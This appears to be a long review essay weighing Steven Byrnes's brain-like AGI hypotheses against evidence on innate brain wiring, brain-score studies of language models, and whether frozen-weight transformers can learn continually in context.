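Byrnes applies this limit to the cerebellum, where about 50 billion granule cells mix incoming signals in many combinations. He finds it hard to imagine the genome fixing exactly which inputs each cell receives. If the fine wiring is random, evolution could not have set the connections of the neurons that receive the granule cells' output, so those neurons have to learn what the output means. Genetically identical fruit flies have different wiring in a similar set of cells, which offers some support. The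 neuroscientist in the comments conceded the point for the cerebellum and the fly but not for the cortex, where connections from the main input layer to the next follow specific patterns.

However, a genome too small to list the brain's connections might still produce a brain that works straight away. Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. They used a small "genome" network that took the labels of any two neurons in a much larger network and returned the strength of the connection between them. They alternated between training the large network on a task and training the small one to reproduce the resulting weights. Over many rounds, this produced wiring that was both useful and easy to compress.

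In the test on handwritten digits, the small network had about 2,000 parameters and the large one about 600,000. Using only its "inherited" weights, before any training of its own, the large network classified 94% of new digits correctly. Full training from random weights gave about 98%, and guessing would give 10%. Shuffling the inherited weights reduced performance to chance, so the pattern of connections mattered, not just the typical size of the weights. On small colour photographs, with a small network 92 times smaller than the large one, the large network scored 76% before training, compared with 89% for a fully trained network.

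This undercuts any direct inference from a small genome to a cortex that starts random, but it doesn't show that the cortex starts out structured. The digit genome was 322 times smaller than its network, compared with a factor of 600,000 for the human brain, and each genome served a single narrow task. The genomic bottleneck also limits innate content in a way that fits Byrnes's view. An edge detector compresses well because the same rule applies across the whole visual field, while thousands of unrelated facts don't compress well.

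### What newborns can do

Zador's main argument is that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. Spiders hunt from birth and colts walk within hours, which leaves almost no time to learn. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. Natural selection should favour innate abilities. If one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth and another needs a month to reach that level from 50%, the first will outcompete the second, other things being equal.

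Byrnes can accept nearly all of these examples. His hypothesis is about where in the brain innate behaviour comes from, and he complains that Zador treats the whole brain as a single unit. The brainstem and hypothalamus could handle walking, hunting and perhaps burrowing. He cites a 2023 review by Blumberg and Adolph, who argue that the cortex has no control over a human newborn's eye, face, head and limb movements, and gains it only slowly over the first year and beyond. If they are right, the human cortex is unlikely to be the source of newborn abilities. The helplessness of human newborns also fits Byrnes's view better than the selection argument, and Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their own simple model of selection doesn't explain it.

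Infant studies in the "core knowledge" tradition raise a harder problem, because the reported abilities seem too abstract for the brainstem to produce. In an experiment Karen Wynn published in 1992, five-month-olds watched a doll disappear behind a screen and then saw a second doll join it. When the screen dropped, they looked longer if there was one doll than if there were two, as if they had expected two. Developmental psychologists such as Elizabeth Spelke take results like this as evidence of innate systems for representing objects and number.

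Byrnes asks three questions about any such finding: whether the effect is real, whether the infant could have learned it, and which part of the brain produces it. Newborns stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music, which casts doubt on the long-held belief that they do it to imitate adults. A three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn. Wynn's infants were older than that, so her experiment can't show that their expectations were innate.

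Faces are the best test case, since newborns prefer them and adults have a patch of cortex that specialises in them. *Complex computation from developmental priors* lists fetuses' recognition of face-like shapes among the abilities that development seems to build in. Zador cites monkeys that preferred faces the first time they saw any, and suggests that innate circuits provide a scaffold for learning particular faces. Byrnes attributes the early preference to the brainstem, which directs the infant's attention to faces and so gives the cortex many faces to learn from.

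The two accounts differ on what happens to the cortex of an animal that never sees a face. Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported in 2017 that monkeys raised without exposure to faces did not develop the usual face patches, although their visual cortex was otherwise organised normally. The missing face patches favour Byrnes's account, but the otherwise normal organisation suggests that a good deal of the visual cortex's structure does not depend on what the animal sees.

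An essay in Asterisk sympathetic to Byrnes cites a 2023 survey of the mouse brain, which found that a disproportionate number of the brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution put specific instincts in those regions and a general-purpose learner elsewhere. But variety among cells is only indirect evidence of innate content, and the essay calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

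Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from having assumed the hypothesis for years and found that it kept producing satisfying explanations. That is a reason for him to keep using the hypothesis, but other people can't easily check that reason. The evidence supports a strong difference between the two subsystems, and the case for learning from scratch is better for the cerebellum than for the cortex. But the evidence doesn't establish that the cortex starts at chance. The findings would fit at least as well with a cortex that has some useful wiring at birth and then learns nearly everything an adult knows.

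### Language models start from random weights too

An untrained language model gives every token roughly the same probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its loss starts near ln(100,000) ≈ 11.5 nats, the same as uniform guessing. If Zador is right about animals, a language model learns from scratch more completely than a person does. Learning from scratch would therefore separate brain-like AGI from language-model-based AGI only if its definition were narrowed, either by limiting how much data the learner may use or by ruling out human text.

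Large language models train on far more language than a child encounters. The organisers of BabyLM, a yearly competition for training language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child takes in fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much language.

The BabyLM competition limits entrants to 100 million words of training text, or 10 million in a stricter version. On its tests of grammar and language understanding, the winning entries of 2023 outscored models trained on trillions of words. In 2024 the organisers found that entries which used more computation tended to do better, and that no entry in the track combining text with images beat their baseline models. Learning grammar evidently takes far less text than frontier models consume. The tests covered little of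 the specialist knowledge that models gain from trillions of extra words, which a child doesn't get from 100 million words either.

Counting words is also unfair because it leaves out that a child sees, touches, moves and can ask questions. A child may also have a head start from evolution, which makes it hard to define learning from scratch by data efficiency. Zador attributes the speed of animal learning to innate structure. If he is right, people's ability to learn from so little data is evidence that they do not learn from scratch. Byrnes has to attribute this efficiency to a better learning algorithm instead.

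The experiment by Shuvaev and colleagues slightly supports his view. On the photographs, the network with inherited weights started at a higher level, but from there it improved at the same rate as a network that had reached that level by ordinary training. So, at least in small networks, innate content can improve initial performance without making later learning faster. In any case, data efficiency is a matter of degree, and a language model that needed a thousandth of the text would still be a language model.

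### Inventing a language

Dependence on human text might separate brain-like AGI from language-model-based AGI more clearly. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes argues that people developed language, science and a global economy with no outside help, while language models can't invent language unless their training data already contains some. His examples include Nicaraguan Sign Language. In the late 1970s, Nicaragua began bringing deaf children together in new schools. Most had no shared language, only gestures they had worked out with their families. The teachers concentrated on spoken Spanish, but the children created a sign language among themselves, and younger children who arrived later made its grammar richer and more regular.

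Byrnes is clearly right about pure text prediction, since without text there is nothing to predict. But neural networks that started with random weights have invented simple languages under a different kind of training. Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, placed simulated agents in a flat world with coloured landmarks. An agent's private goal might require a different agent to move to a certain landmark. The agents could move and send one another symbols that had no meaning at the start, and training pushed them to increase a shared reward. Although their training included no human language, they came to use different symbols for actions, landmarks and other agents, and combined the symbols into short instructions.

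This result falls far short of what the children in Nicaragua did. The networks were small and were not language models, and the researchers had to add a pressure towards a small vocabulary to get symbols that combined well. Later in 2017, Satwik Kottur and colleagues found that agents in a question-and-answer game often solved it with codes that couldn't be broken into meaningful parts, unless the experimenters restricted their vocabulary and memory. In 2019, Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues found that agents used their longest messages for the most common items, whereas human languages tend to use short words for common things.

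Still, the experiments show that the argument from language invention is about what a system trains on, rather than whether it starts from scratch. Text predictors and Mordatch and Abbeel's agents both start from random weights, but a text predictor needs recorded text, while the agents needed a world, a reward and someone to talk to. The children had all three too, and their reward included an innate interest in other people if Byrnes is right about the brainstem. Engineers could train a transformer in the same way. So "doesn't need human text" describes a real difference between imitation and learning from reward, and belongs with the features that concern reward.

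### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

Pretraining can also be compared to evolution instead of childhood. Zador suggested something similar in 2019, when he wrote that one might as well call the supervised training of networks "supervised evolution", because it has to do the work of both evolution and individual learning. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the pretraining of language models "crappy evolution". He meant that engineers can't rerun evolution, so they train models to imitate internet text, which gives other kinds of learning, such as reinforcement learning, a workable starting point.

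Byrnes rejects the phrase "evolutionary pretraining" for the brain because it implies that the cortex starts with useful weights, like a network already trained on a related task. He thinks the newborn cortex has none, but that claim is contested, and his objection depends on it.

A stronger objection, which doesn't depend on that claim, is that pretraining and evolution pass on very different amounts and kinds of information. A language model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, nearly 200 times as much as the human genome. Zador argues similarly that when engineers reuse trained networks of any kind, they copy most or all of the connections, whereas an animal inherits only what its genome can encode, and that limit favours general rules over specific content. Much of what pretraining supplies is cultural knowledge, such as the capital of Australia, which people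 learn after birth rather than inherit. Karpathy himself drew a related distinction, saying that pretraining both fills a model with knowledge and builds the circuits that let it reason and learn from its context. Only those circuits resemble what evolution might provide.

The first feature is ambiguous because "from scratch" depends on when the learner's life begins. If a language model's life begins with random weights, it learns from scratch, as most of the brain does on Byrnes's account. If its life begins after pretraining, it starts with enormous human knowledge, and a newborn has nothing comparable even on Zador's account. Under the second reading, the feature separates today's language models from people. But it then describes how much a system knows when it starts to act, and engineers can change that by choosing when to stop pretraining and what to include in it.

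## What brain recordings show about language models

Language models may already resemble the brain in ways that a list of four features misses. Neuroscientists have found that they can use the numbers inside a language model to predict brain activity in people reading or hearing the same words. Some of them concluded that learning to predict text leads a transformer to process language much as people do. If they are right, language models already have part of what the brain-like route aims to build, even though nobody copied it from neuroscience.

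### How to compute a brain score

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. Their method, which most later studies follow, has five steps:

1. People read or listen to language while researchers record their brains. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood flow in thousands of small cubes of tissue, called voxels, about every two seconds. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes on the surface of the brain, usually in people with epilepsy, and can follow changes within a fraction of a second.
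2. The researchers feed the same text to a model and save the numbers at one of its layers. GPT2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 1,600 of them per token.
3. For each voxel or electrode, they use part of the data to fit a weighted sum of these numbers that comes as close as possible to the recorded activity.
4. They apply the same weights to text that they left out of the fitting, and measure the correlation r between predicted and recorded activity.
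5. They divide r by the noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest correlation that any predictor could reach with such noisy recordings. A common way to estimate it is to test how well other people's brain activity predicts one person's.

brain score = r(predicted, recorded) / noise ceiling

For example, if the ceiling is 0.32, a correlation of 0.24 gives a brain score of 75%. The language model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

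GPT2-XL did best overall, scoring close to 100% on two datasets and 32% on the third, in which people listened to stories. Each score is a percentage of the dataset's ceiling, and the ceilings were low. On the main dataset the ceiling was a correlation of 0.32, so a perfect score would account for only about a tenth of the variation in the recordings (0.32² ≈ 0.10).

Schrimpf and colleagues found that models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores (r = 0.44). No other language task they tried showed this relationship. They took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction. Models with random weights also scored well above chance, which suggested that the transformer design itself was somewhat brain-like. *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (Caucheteux and King, 2022) studied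 a much larger group, 102 people who read 400 sentences. It also found that a model's similarity to the brain depended mainly on how well it predicted words from their context.

Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) looked for signs of prediction in the brain in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*. Nine people with epilepsy listened to a 30-minute podcast while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Activity before a word began carried information about the word that GPT-2 expected, even when a different word followed. About 400 milliseconds after a word began, activity was higher if GPT-2 had given that word a low probability. The researchers also predicted brain activity from the numbers GPT-2 uses to represent each word in context. These predictions got substantially worse when the numbers for a word such as "monkey" in one sentence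 were swapped with those for the same word in another.

From this they argued that brains and models like GPT-2 both predict the next word, register how surprising it is when it arrives, and represent words according to context. They also wrote that the two process words through different internal mechanisms.

### Scores without language

*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. In the main dataset, people read passages of three or four sentences, with one brain scan per sentence. Brain signals drift slowly, so scans taken close together look alike whatever the person is reading. Earlier studies had randomly assigned sentences to fitting or testing, so a test sentence often had neighbours from its own passage in the fitting data.

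To see how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor with no linguistic content, only a record of which scans came from the same passage and how close together they were. It outscored GPT2-XL, and it accounted for about 82% of what GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other. When they held out whole passages, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers nearly reversed.

They found that sentence length and position in the passage fully explained the untrained model's score. For the trained model, those two features plus fixed word meanings explained most of the score, and the senses of ambiguous words and sentence structure explained a little more. The near-perfect score and the argument about transformer design therefore lose most of their support on this dataset, though a small effect of context remains.

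Word length is another confound. Language models trained only on text predicted activity in the auditory cortex, which processes the basic features of speech. Words with more letters tend to have more sounds, so a model that tracks spelling can appear to model hearing. *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics* (2023) reports that the prediction score fell by more than 30% when information about the number of letters was removed. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, describes a more direct test. Her team located and disrupted a model's representation of word length, and the model could no longer predict auditory cortex activity. Toneva adds that the team caught this error only because researchers already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. Researchers don't have a complete list of confounds to check for in the language areas.

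### What survives stricter tests

In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) compared eight models from the open Pythia family with recordings from the language network, a set of mostly left-sided brain regions that respond selectively to language. The models had 14 million to 6.9 billion weights and were tested at 34 points during training on about 300 billion tokens. The researchers held out whole topics or stories for testing and checked that real text scored higher than random strings of tokens.

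Brain scores barely moved for the first 128 million tokens, then climbed steeply and peaked at about 2 to 8 billion. Scores on grammar tests followed a similar path, while scores on tests of world knowledge and reasoning kept rising long afterwards. Early on, models that predicted text better also had higher brain scores, but this relationship faded after about 2 billion tokens. This is a problem for the claim that brains and language models are optimised for the same thing, because the models kept getting better at predicting text without getting closer to the brain. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the models had by then become better than people at predicting the next word.

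Average scores conceal large differences between datasets. These are the results for a small newer model, SmolLM2-360M, after training on 4 trillion tokens:

| Recordings | People | Material | Noise ceiling | Brain score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pereira, fMRI | 9 and 6, in two experiments | Short passages, read | 0.09 and 0.14 | 105% |
| Fedorenko, ECoG | 5 | 52 eight-word sentences, read | 0.22 | 82% |
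| Tuckute, fMRI | 5 | 1,000 six-word sentences, read | 0.56 | 63% |
| Blank, fMRI | 5 | Eight stories, heard | 0.18 | 13% |
| Narratives, fMRI | 5 | Two stories, heard | 0.18 | 5% |

A score above 100% is possible because the ceiling is only an estimate. The model did well on sentences and short passages but badly on stories, which are closer to how people normally use language.

The six-word sentences give the best evidence that the match involves language. They are all the same length, and each person read them one at a time in a random order, so neither sentence length nor position in a passage can explain the 63%. Greta Tuckute and colleagues, who made these recordings, also used GPT2-XL to choose new sentences that should strongly raise or lower activity in the language network. The sentences chosen to raise activity almost doubled the response, and those chosen to lower it almost completely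 suppressed it, which could not have happened if the model's predictions had reflected only scanner drift.

Untrained models still reached about half the score of trained ones in the stricter tests. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute this to the way even an untrained transformer mixes information from neighbouring words, whereas Feghhi and colleagues found that length and position could fully explain it in the dataset they examined. Either way, a network that has learned nothing can get much of the brain score of a trained one, so only the gain during training is evidence about the effect of learning to predict.

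Researchers also disagree about whether larger models are more brain-like. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (Ren, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compared 23 models and found that similarity to brain recordings increased with model size and the amount of training data. When AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same number of units from every model, so that larger models had no extra variables for fitting the brain data, the larger models' advantage disappeared. The two groups also measured similarity differently, and AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the measure Ren's group used was worse at distinguishing real text from random tokens.

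*From Language to Cognition* describes in its subtitle how language models "outgrow" the human language network, but it did not find that they come to resemble other parts of the brain. AlKhamissi and colleagues did not measure the networks involved in reasoning or in understanding other minds, because the material used in the public recordings doesn't reliably engage them. They expect models' similarity scores for the reasoning network to rise with their reasoning ability, but this has not been tested. The online magazine Foom nevertheless presented such findings as support for seeing commercial AI as "profoundly brain-like". AlKhamissi told the magazine that the similarity was probably still improving, but that he and his colleagues were not completely sure.

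### Newer results on both sides

In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues used brain recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Their main model, a multilingual version of BERT (a transformer that learns to fill in missing words), predicted activity in similar brain regions across all three languages. But FastText, which represents each word with the same numbers wherever it appears, predicted activity as well or better overall. They also found no consistent progression from early layers matching sensory areas to late layers matching higher ones, and how improbable each word was under the model did not account for which layers predicted activity best.

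The comparison with FastText limited how much context could help, because the model saw only the current sentence, about 15 words on average. Goldstein and colleagues gave GPT-2 up to 1,024 tokens and found a clear benefit from context. The results on layers may conflict less than they seem to, since fMRI is too slow to follow the processing of a single word. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* uses electrical recordings and reports that the order of layers in GPT2-XL and Llama 2 matches the order in which activity unfolds in Broca's area.

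Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, applied a much stricter test. A model had to beat controls such as random features and time-shifted copies of its own features, and reproduce the pattern of similarity between one brain and another. In all 146 of the final comparisons, controls could explain the apparent match. This is weaker evidence against alignment than it sounds, because only 35 of the 414 prediction tests gave a positive correlation even before the controls, so the analysis mostly failed to reproduce the effect it was meant to explain. In one of the three datasets, recordings from one person's brain also failed the similarity test when Jia used them in place of a model. Jia limits the conclusion to the data analysed.

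Other recent work suggests that the features behind brain scores matter for language. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports that models begin to predict the left hemisphere better than the right after about 10 billion tokens of training, which coincides with their mastery of grammar but not with their progress in arithmetic. Sentence length and slow drift would not obviously produce this pattern. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers trained models to predict brain activity badly while trying to preserve their ability to model text. These models did worse on linguistic tests than comparison models that had kept their ability to predict brain activity.

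### From similar representations to similar algorithms

If a model reached the ceiling on every dataset with every confound removed, its layers would contain the information needed to predict the measurable activity of the language network. But the model could still have computed that information differently from the brain, just as two sorting programs can produce the same ordered list through different steps.

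The fitted weights hide some differences as well. Let x be the list of numbers in one network's layer, and suppose a second network's layer contains Ax, where the matrix A mixes those numbers in a reversible way. If a weighted sum wᵀx predicts a voxel, the second network can make exactly the same prediction, because

wᵀx = (wᵀA⁻¹)(Ax)

With unrestricted linear fitting, the two networks must get identical brain scores, even if their individual units behave quite differently.

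In *Lost in Translation*, Tosato, Notsawo and colleagues (2024) use Marr's levels to make the general argument that a match between inputs, outputs or intermediate representations is evidence mainly about the computational level and leaves the algorithm open. Transformers that predict the next word, transformers that fill in gaps and older recurrent networks all correlate with brain activity, and researchers don't agree on which does so best. To support a claim about algorithms, Tosato and colleagues would test whether comparable disruptions have comparable effects in brains and models. Researchers have begun to do this. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), they have found language-selective units in 18 language models, and disabling these units damages language performance far more than disabling random ones. This resembles the effects of damage to the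 brain's language areas, but it shows a similar division of labour rather than the same procedure.

Kinds of training other than text prediction can also produce some match with brain activity. In *Modeling the language cortex with form-independent and enriched representations of sentence meaning* (2025), vision models processed pictures of what sentences described, and the models' activations predicted activity in the language cortex of people who had read the sentences. One explanation, from *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, is that next-word prediction happens to be a good way to discover features of language that are useful for many purposes. The brain could use those features without having learned them by predicting words.

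This evidence comes closer to addressing learning from scratch than any of the other three features. *Brain-AI convergence* cites computational work against the view that core language functions must be innate, and the BabyLM results also count against that view. But a brain score compares an already trained model with an adult's language network. The score might be the same whether that network acquired its representations entirely through experience or with help from innate wiring.

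The recordings don't test online lifelong learning, because GPT-2's weights were fixed, while the listeners' brains could change as they heard the podcast. Goldstein and colleagues list surprise among the shared principles, but they calculated GPT-2's surprise for their own analysis, and GPT-2 didn't learn from it. A relevant experiment would compare how representations in people and in a model change as both learn something new.

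The podcast study supports one ingredient of model-based reinforcement learning, prediction. Byrnes would expect that result anyway, because in his account the cortex learns from surprises. These experiments didn't test the other ingredients, since people read or listened without having to choose actions or plan how to get a reward. Yang and colleagues did find relatively high scores in the caudate and putamen, parts of the striatum involved in learning from reward. But a correlation with the words of a story doesn't show whether those areas were processing reward. The team analysed 16 regions below the cortex, but not the hypothalamus, where Byrnes places much of the innate reward module.

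## The argument that fixed weights cannot support lifelong learning

Online lifelong learning is the feature that deployed language models most clearly lack, because their weights stop changing when training ends. They may not need it, since a model can adapt to whatever is in its context window, and as context windows keep growing, in-context learning might eventually replace it. In March 2026, Byrnes argued that it won't, writing "You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn", and defended the claim in a long exchange with readers.

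### A frozen copy of a learner

Byrnes reserves the term "continual learning" for systems that choose actions and have a rule that permanently changes their weights so that later choices are better. His examples are the human brain, DeepMind's board-game program AlphaZero, and the deep Q network, an earlier DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games from reward. Such a learner can start out random and become expert, building new learning on old and finding strategies that nobody has shown it. Keeping track of facts isn't enough, since a 15-year-old with an excellent filing system still has to spend years in a field to become an expert.

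Suppose a transformer watches a deep Q network learn the game Breakout over a million steps, and trains to predict each move. Engineers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes's argument runs as follows:

1. The deep Q network improved by changing its weights again and again, and each change built on earlier ones.
2. The frozen transformer can't change its weights, so it has to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while reading its context.
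3. A trained transformer can do only what fits into its forward passes (single runs through its layers), and millions of steps of a different large learning algorithm don't fit.
4. The only practical way to find out what a learner becomes after millions of updates is therefore to carry out the updates, with code that changes weights. A system that does this is no longer learning by imitation.

He expects the transformer to copy the kinds of play it saw, but not to keep improving over another ten million moves until it plays in ways its teacher never did, even if all those moves fit in its context window.

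Byrnes limits the claim to what is feasible in practice. He grants that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power, which could consider every possible program, would find the deep Q network's own program and run it. He also allows for short spans of learning, and writes that future language models might reproduce what a sealed group of human geniuses could work out in a minute, but not what they could work out in a century.

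Most of the argument's force is in the third step, which doesn't mention imitation. As one reader pointed out, a transformer has the same limits however its weights came about. Another reader asked whether the argument covered models that had also been through reinforcement learning, and Byrnes replied that he had run several beliefs together. Three of them matter here:

- Training a network to copy a learner's behaviour doesn't give it the learner's ability to go on learning.
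- Meta-learning doesn't either. Meta-learning means training a system on many tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones, and Byrnes includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. He says this broader claim is the one that his argument really supports.
- A model can't fluently use a large set of interrelated new concepts that appear only in its context window. It needs nearly all of them in its weights.

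Byrnes also thinks that language models rely mainly on imitation, but that is a separate question. Each of the three claims could be false without the others being false. For example, if a network trained by reward and then frozen went on learning indefinitely, the second claim would be false, but the first could still be true. The third is the easiest to test on a language model, and Byrnes has described how to do it.

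### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes strongly predicts that a language model would fail the following test. Developers would remove every trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, from the model's training text. After training, they would put one or more linear algebra textbooks into its context window and ask hard questions that the books don't answer directly.

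His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. For example, an eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches or shrinks but keeps on the same line. To understand that, a reader needs to know what a matrix is and how it multiplies a vector. Most sentences in the textbook connect one unfamiliar idea to another. The model has to make enough sense of all this in a single forward pass to write a useful first token. It gets another pass for the second token, but its weights are the same, so the textbook is as unintelligible as before.

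A person with the same books would also be lost at first. After some weeks of study, her brain would have changed, and she would easily understand sentences that had meant nothing to her. Byrnes thinks this change matters much more than her notes. If she could send the notes back in time to before she started, her earlier self would still need weeks to learn the subject.

One reader replied that a model can change its context as it goes. It can work out an idea, write an explanation of it, and read that explanation on every later pass. The reader also pointed to the key-value cache, which stores part of what each layer computed at each position for use at later positions. After the model has written a good explanation of matrices, the cached numbers at the closing full stop might hold a rich representation of the concept. The reader argued that, for the next pass, updating the cache isn't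 much different in principle from updating the weights.

Byrnes answered that the model's own notes are equivalent to more textbook pages. The model still has to read the books and notes together in one pass, and he doesn't think any text could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a network that has never encountered linear algebra.

He is right that the cache adds less than it seems to. In a standard transformer, engineers could delete it and recompute the same numbers from the text and the weights. The cache saves time, but anything the model keeps from its earlier thinking has to be in the text it wrote.

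Written words can carry results forward. Someone multiplying two long numbers on paper doesn't redo the first line to work out the second. The disagreement is about whether understanding a concept works the same way, with later passes building on what earlier ones finished, or whether each new reading has to start again. The reader thought reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, to try several, and to notice when one isn't helping. He agreed that current models are bad at this and would fail the test. He also doubted that automating AI research requires new concepts on the scale of linear algebra.

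Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes proposed it. As indirect evidence, he notes that companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, and that models struggle most with unusual private codebases full of interlocking details. Both observations are weak evidence for his view. Companies would pay for data even if in-context learning worked well, because learning something once takes less compute than rereading it for every task. And the models of early 2026 had trouble with these codebases, which doesn't show that later models will.

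### Counting the steps

In a single forward pass (Byrnes's "one pass"), each layer can use only what the layers below it computed at the current and earlier positions. In a network with L layers, the longest chain of dependent layer computations is therefore L, however long the text is.

Writing a token gets round this limit, because the token goes back in at the first layer. The next pass can then start from a result that took the previous pass its full depth to reach. If the model writes T tokens,

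maximum sequential steps = L × T

With 100 layers and 10,000 tokens, this comes to 1,000,000 steps, as many as the deep Q network took in Byrnes's example. But everything that passes from the top of the network back to the bottom has to go through the choice of a token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, one choice carries at most

log₂(100,000) ≈ 17 bits

By comparison, the 1,600 numbers in a layer of GPT2-XL take up 25,600 bits per token, at 16 bits each. All 10,000 tokens together carry at most about 166,000 bits, enough to store the weights of a tiny network with around 10,000 of them. So the text allows a very long chain of reasoning, but each step can pass only a little information through it to the next.

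Counting layers is only a rough measure, since each layer involves many operations. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, break the computation down into simple operations with at most two inputs. Adding up n numbers then takes about log₂ n steps, because the additions can happen in pairs, then pairs of pairs. Their measure is the longest chain of such operations between one piece of readable text and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, reading a text of T tokens, they calculate an upper bound of

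11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

At the model's maximum of about 131,000 tokens, log₂ T is 17 and the bound is 11,662 sequential steps. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps, less than 0.2%. This supports Byrnes against the suggestion that longer context windows will be enough by themselves, because a longer window adds hardly any sequential steps for processing the extra text.

### What the theorems settle

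Complexity theorists sort problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the input, n. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what a transformer can compute if it writes a given number of intermediate tokens before it answers:

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can compute |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in a small class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve |
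| About log n | At most what a computer can do with memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Among other things, anything a finite-state machine can do |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps track of which of a fixed number of states it is in. Such a machine can track a ball under shuffled cups. If standard conjectures hold, no transformer that answers immediately can simulate every finite-state machine on inputs of any length. Letting the transformer write down the new state after each symbol removes this limit. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues reached a similar result for transformers with a constant number of layers and limited numerical precision. By writing intermediate tokens, these transformers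 can solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result on planning in problems with states, actions and rewards, the setting of reinforcement learning. If widely believed conjectures are true, low-depth circuits can't solve the general planning problem, so a network would also struggle to do much planning in one pass.

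The theorems support Byrnes's view that a transformer of fixed depth can't carry out an arbitrarily long sequential computation in a single pass, whatever its weights. But they also rule out a strict reading of "impossible", because training a deep Q network for a given number of steps is an ordinary computation, which a suitable transformer could simulate by writing out enough tokens. Byrnes accepts that a language model could in a trivial sense do anything through its context window. It could emulate a general-purpose computer without understanding what the computer was doing, though he doesn't consider this realistic.

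If the simulated network has a million weights and changes all of them at each of a million steps, writing one token for each new value would require a trillion tokens. At 100 tokens a second, that would take more than 300 years, not counting the time needed to calculate the changes.

However, a model that learns in its context doesn't have to simulate another network weight by weight. It could use a different method that keeps its conclusions in compact form, as people do when they write down a theorem. The proofs don't establish whether an efficient method of this kind exists for learning a new science, or whether training would find it. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that suitable weights exist for an idealised transformer, which has slightly non-standard attention and normalisation and numerical precision that grows with the length of the text. Byrnes is confident that real training won't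 produce such a learner and his critics think it might, but both views are judgements.

### Learning steps inside a forward pass

Some learning does fit into a forward pass. In 2022, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed how a simplified attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent, the method that optimisers use to adjust weights. Take the problem of learning a rule y = wx from example pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ). Starting from w = 0, one step of size η on the squared error gives

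w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ

so the prediction for a new input x is

wx = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

Attention can compute the right-hand side directly, without storing the weight w. It multiplies the new input x by each earlier input xᵢ, then adds up the earlier answers yᵢ in proportion to the products xᵢx.

If the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the true rule is y = 2x. With η = 0.1, the first step gives w = 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1, so the prediction for x = 3 is 3, when the right answer is 6. A second layer can take a second step, which brings w to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5. In this example, each further layer halves the remaining error. At one step per layer, a network with 100 layers gets about 100 steps in a pass, which is enough for this problem but far fewer than the deep Q network's million steps. Byrnes cites this work as his reason for allowing that a model might imitate a short burst of learning.

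It is less clear what large language models do when they seem to learn from their context. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) examined Llama 3 70B on three tasks and reported that the model carried out a form of temporal-difference learning. If so, a model trained to predict text can acquire part of a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

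But Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, found that language models make little use of rewards. They had a model attempt the same task repeatedly, with its past attempts and their scores in its context, and it improved. When they reversed the scores, so that good attempts were labelled bad and bad ones good, it improved almost as much. Using random scores or no scores also made little difference. A follow-up gave six small and mid-range models fixed sets of past attempts at coding problems. Performance improved in 147 of the 360 combinations of model and problem, but the true scores beat both the reversed and the random ones in only 14 of those 147. Ties counted against the true scores, so problems that a model solved under every condition may have lowered the number somewhat.

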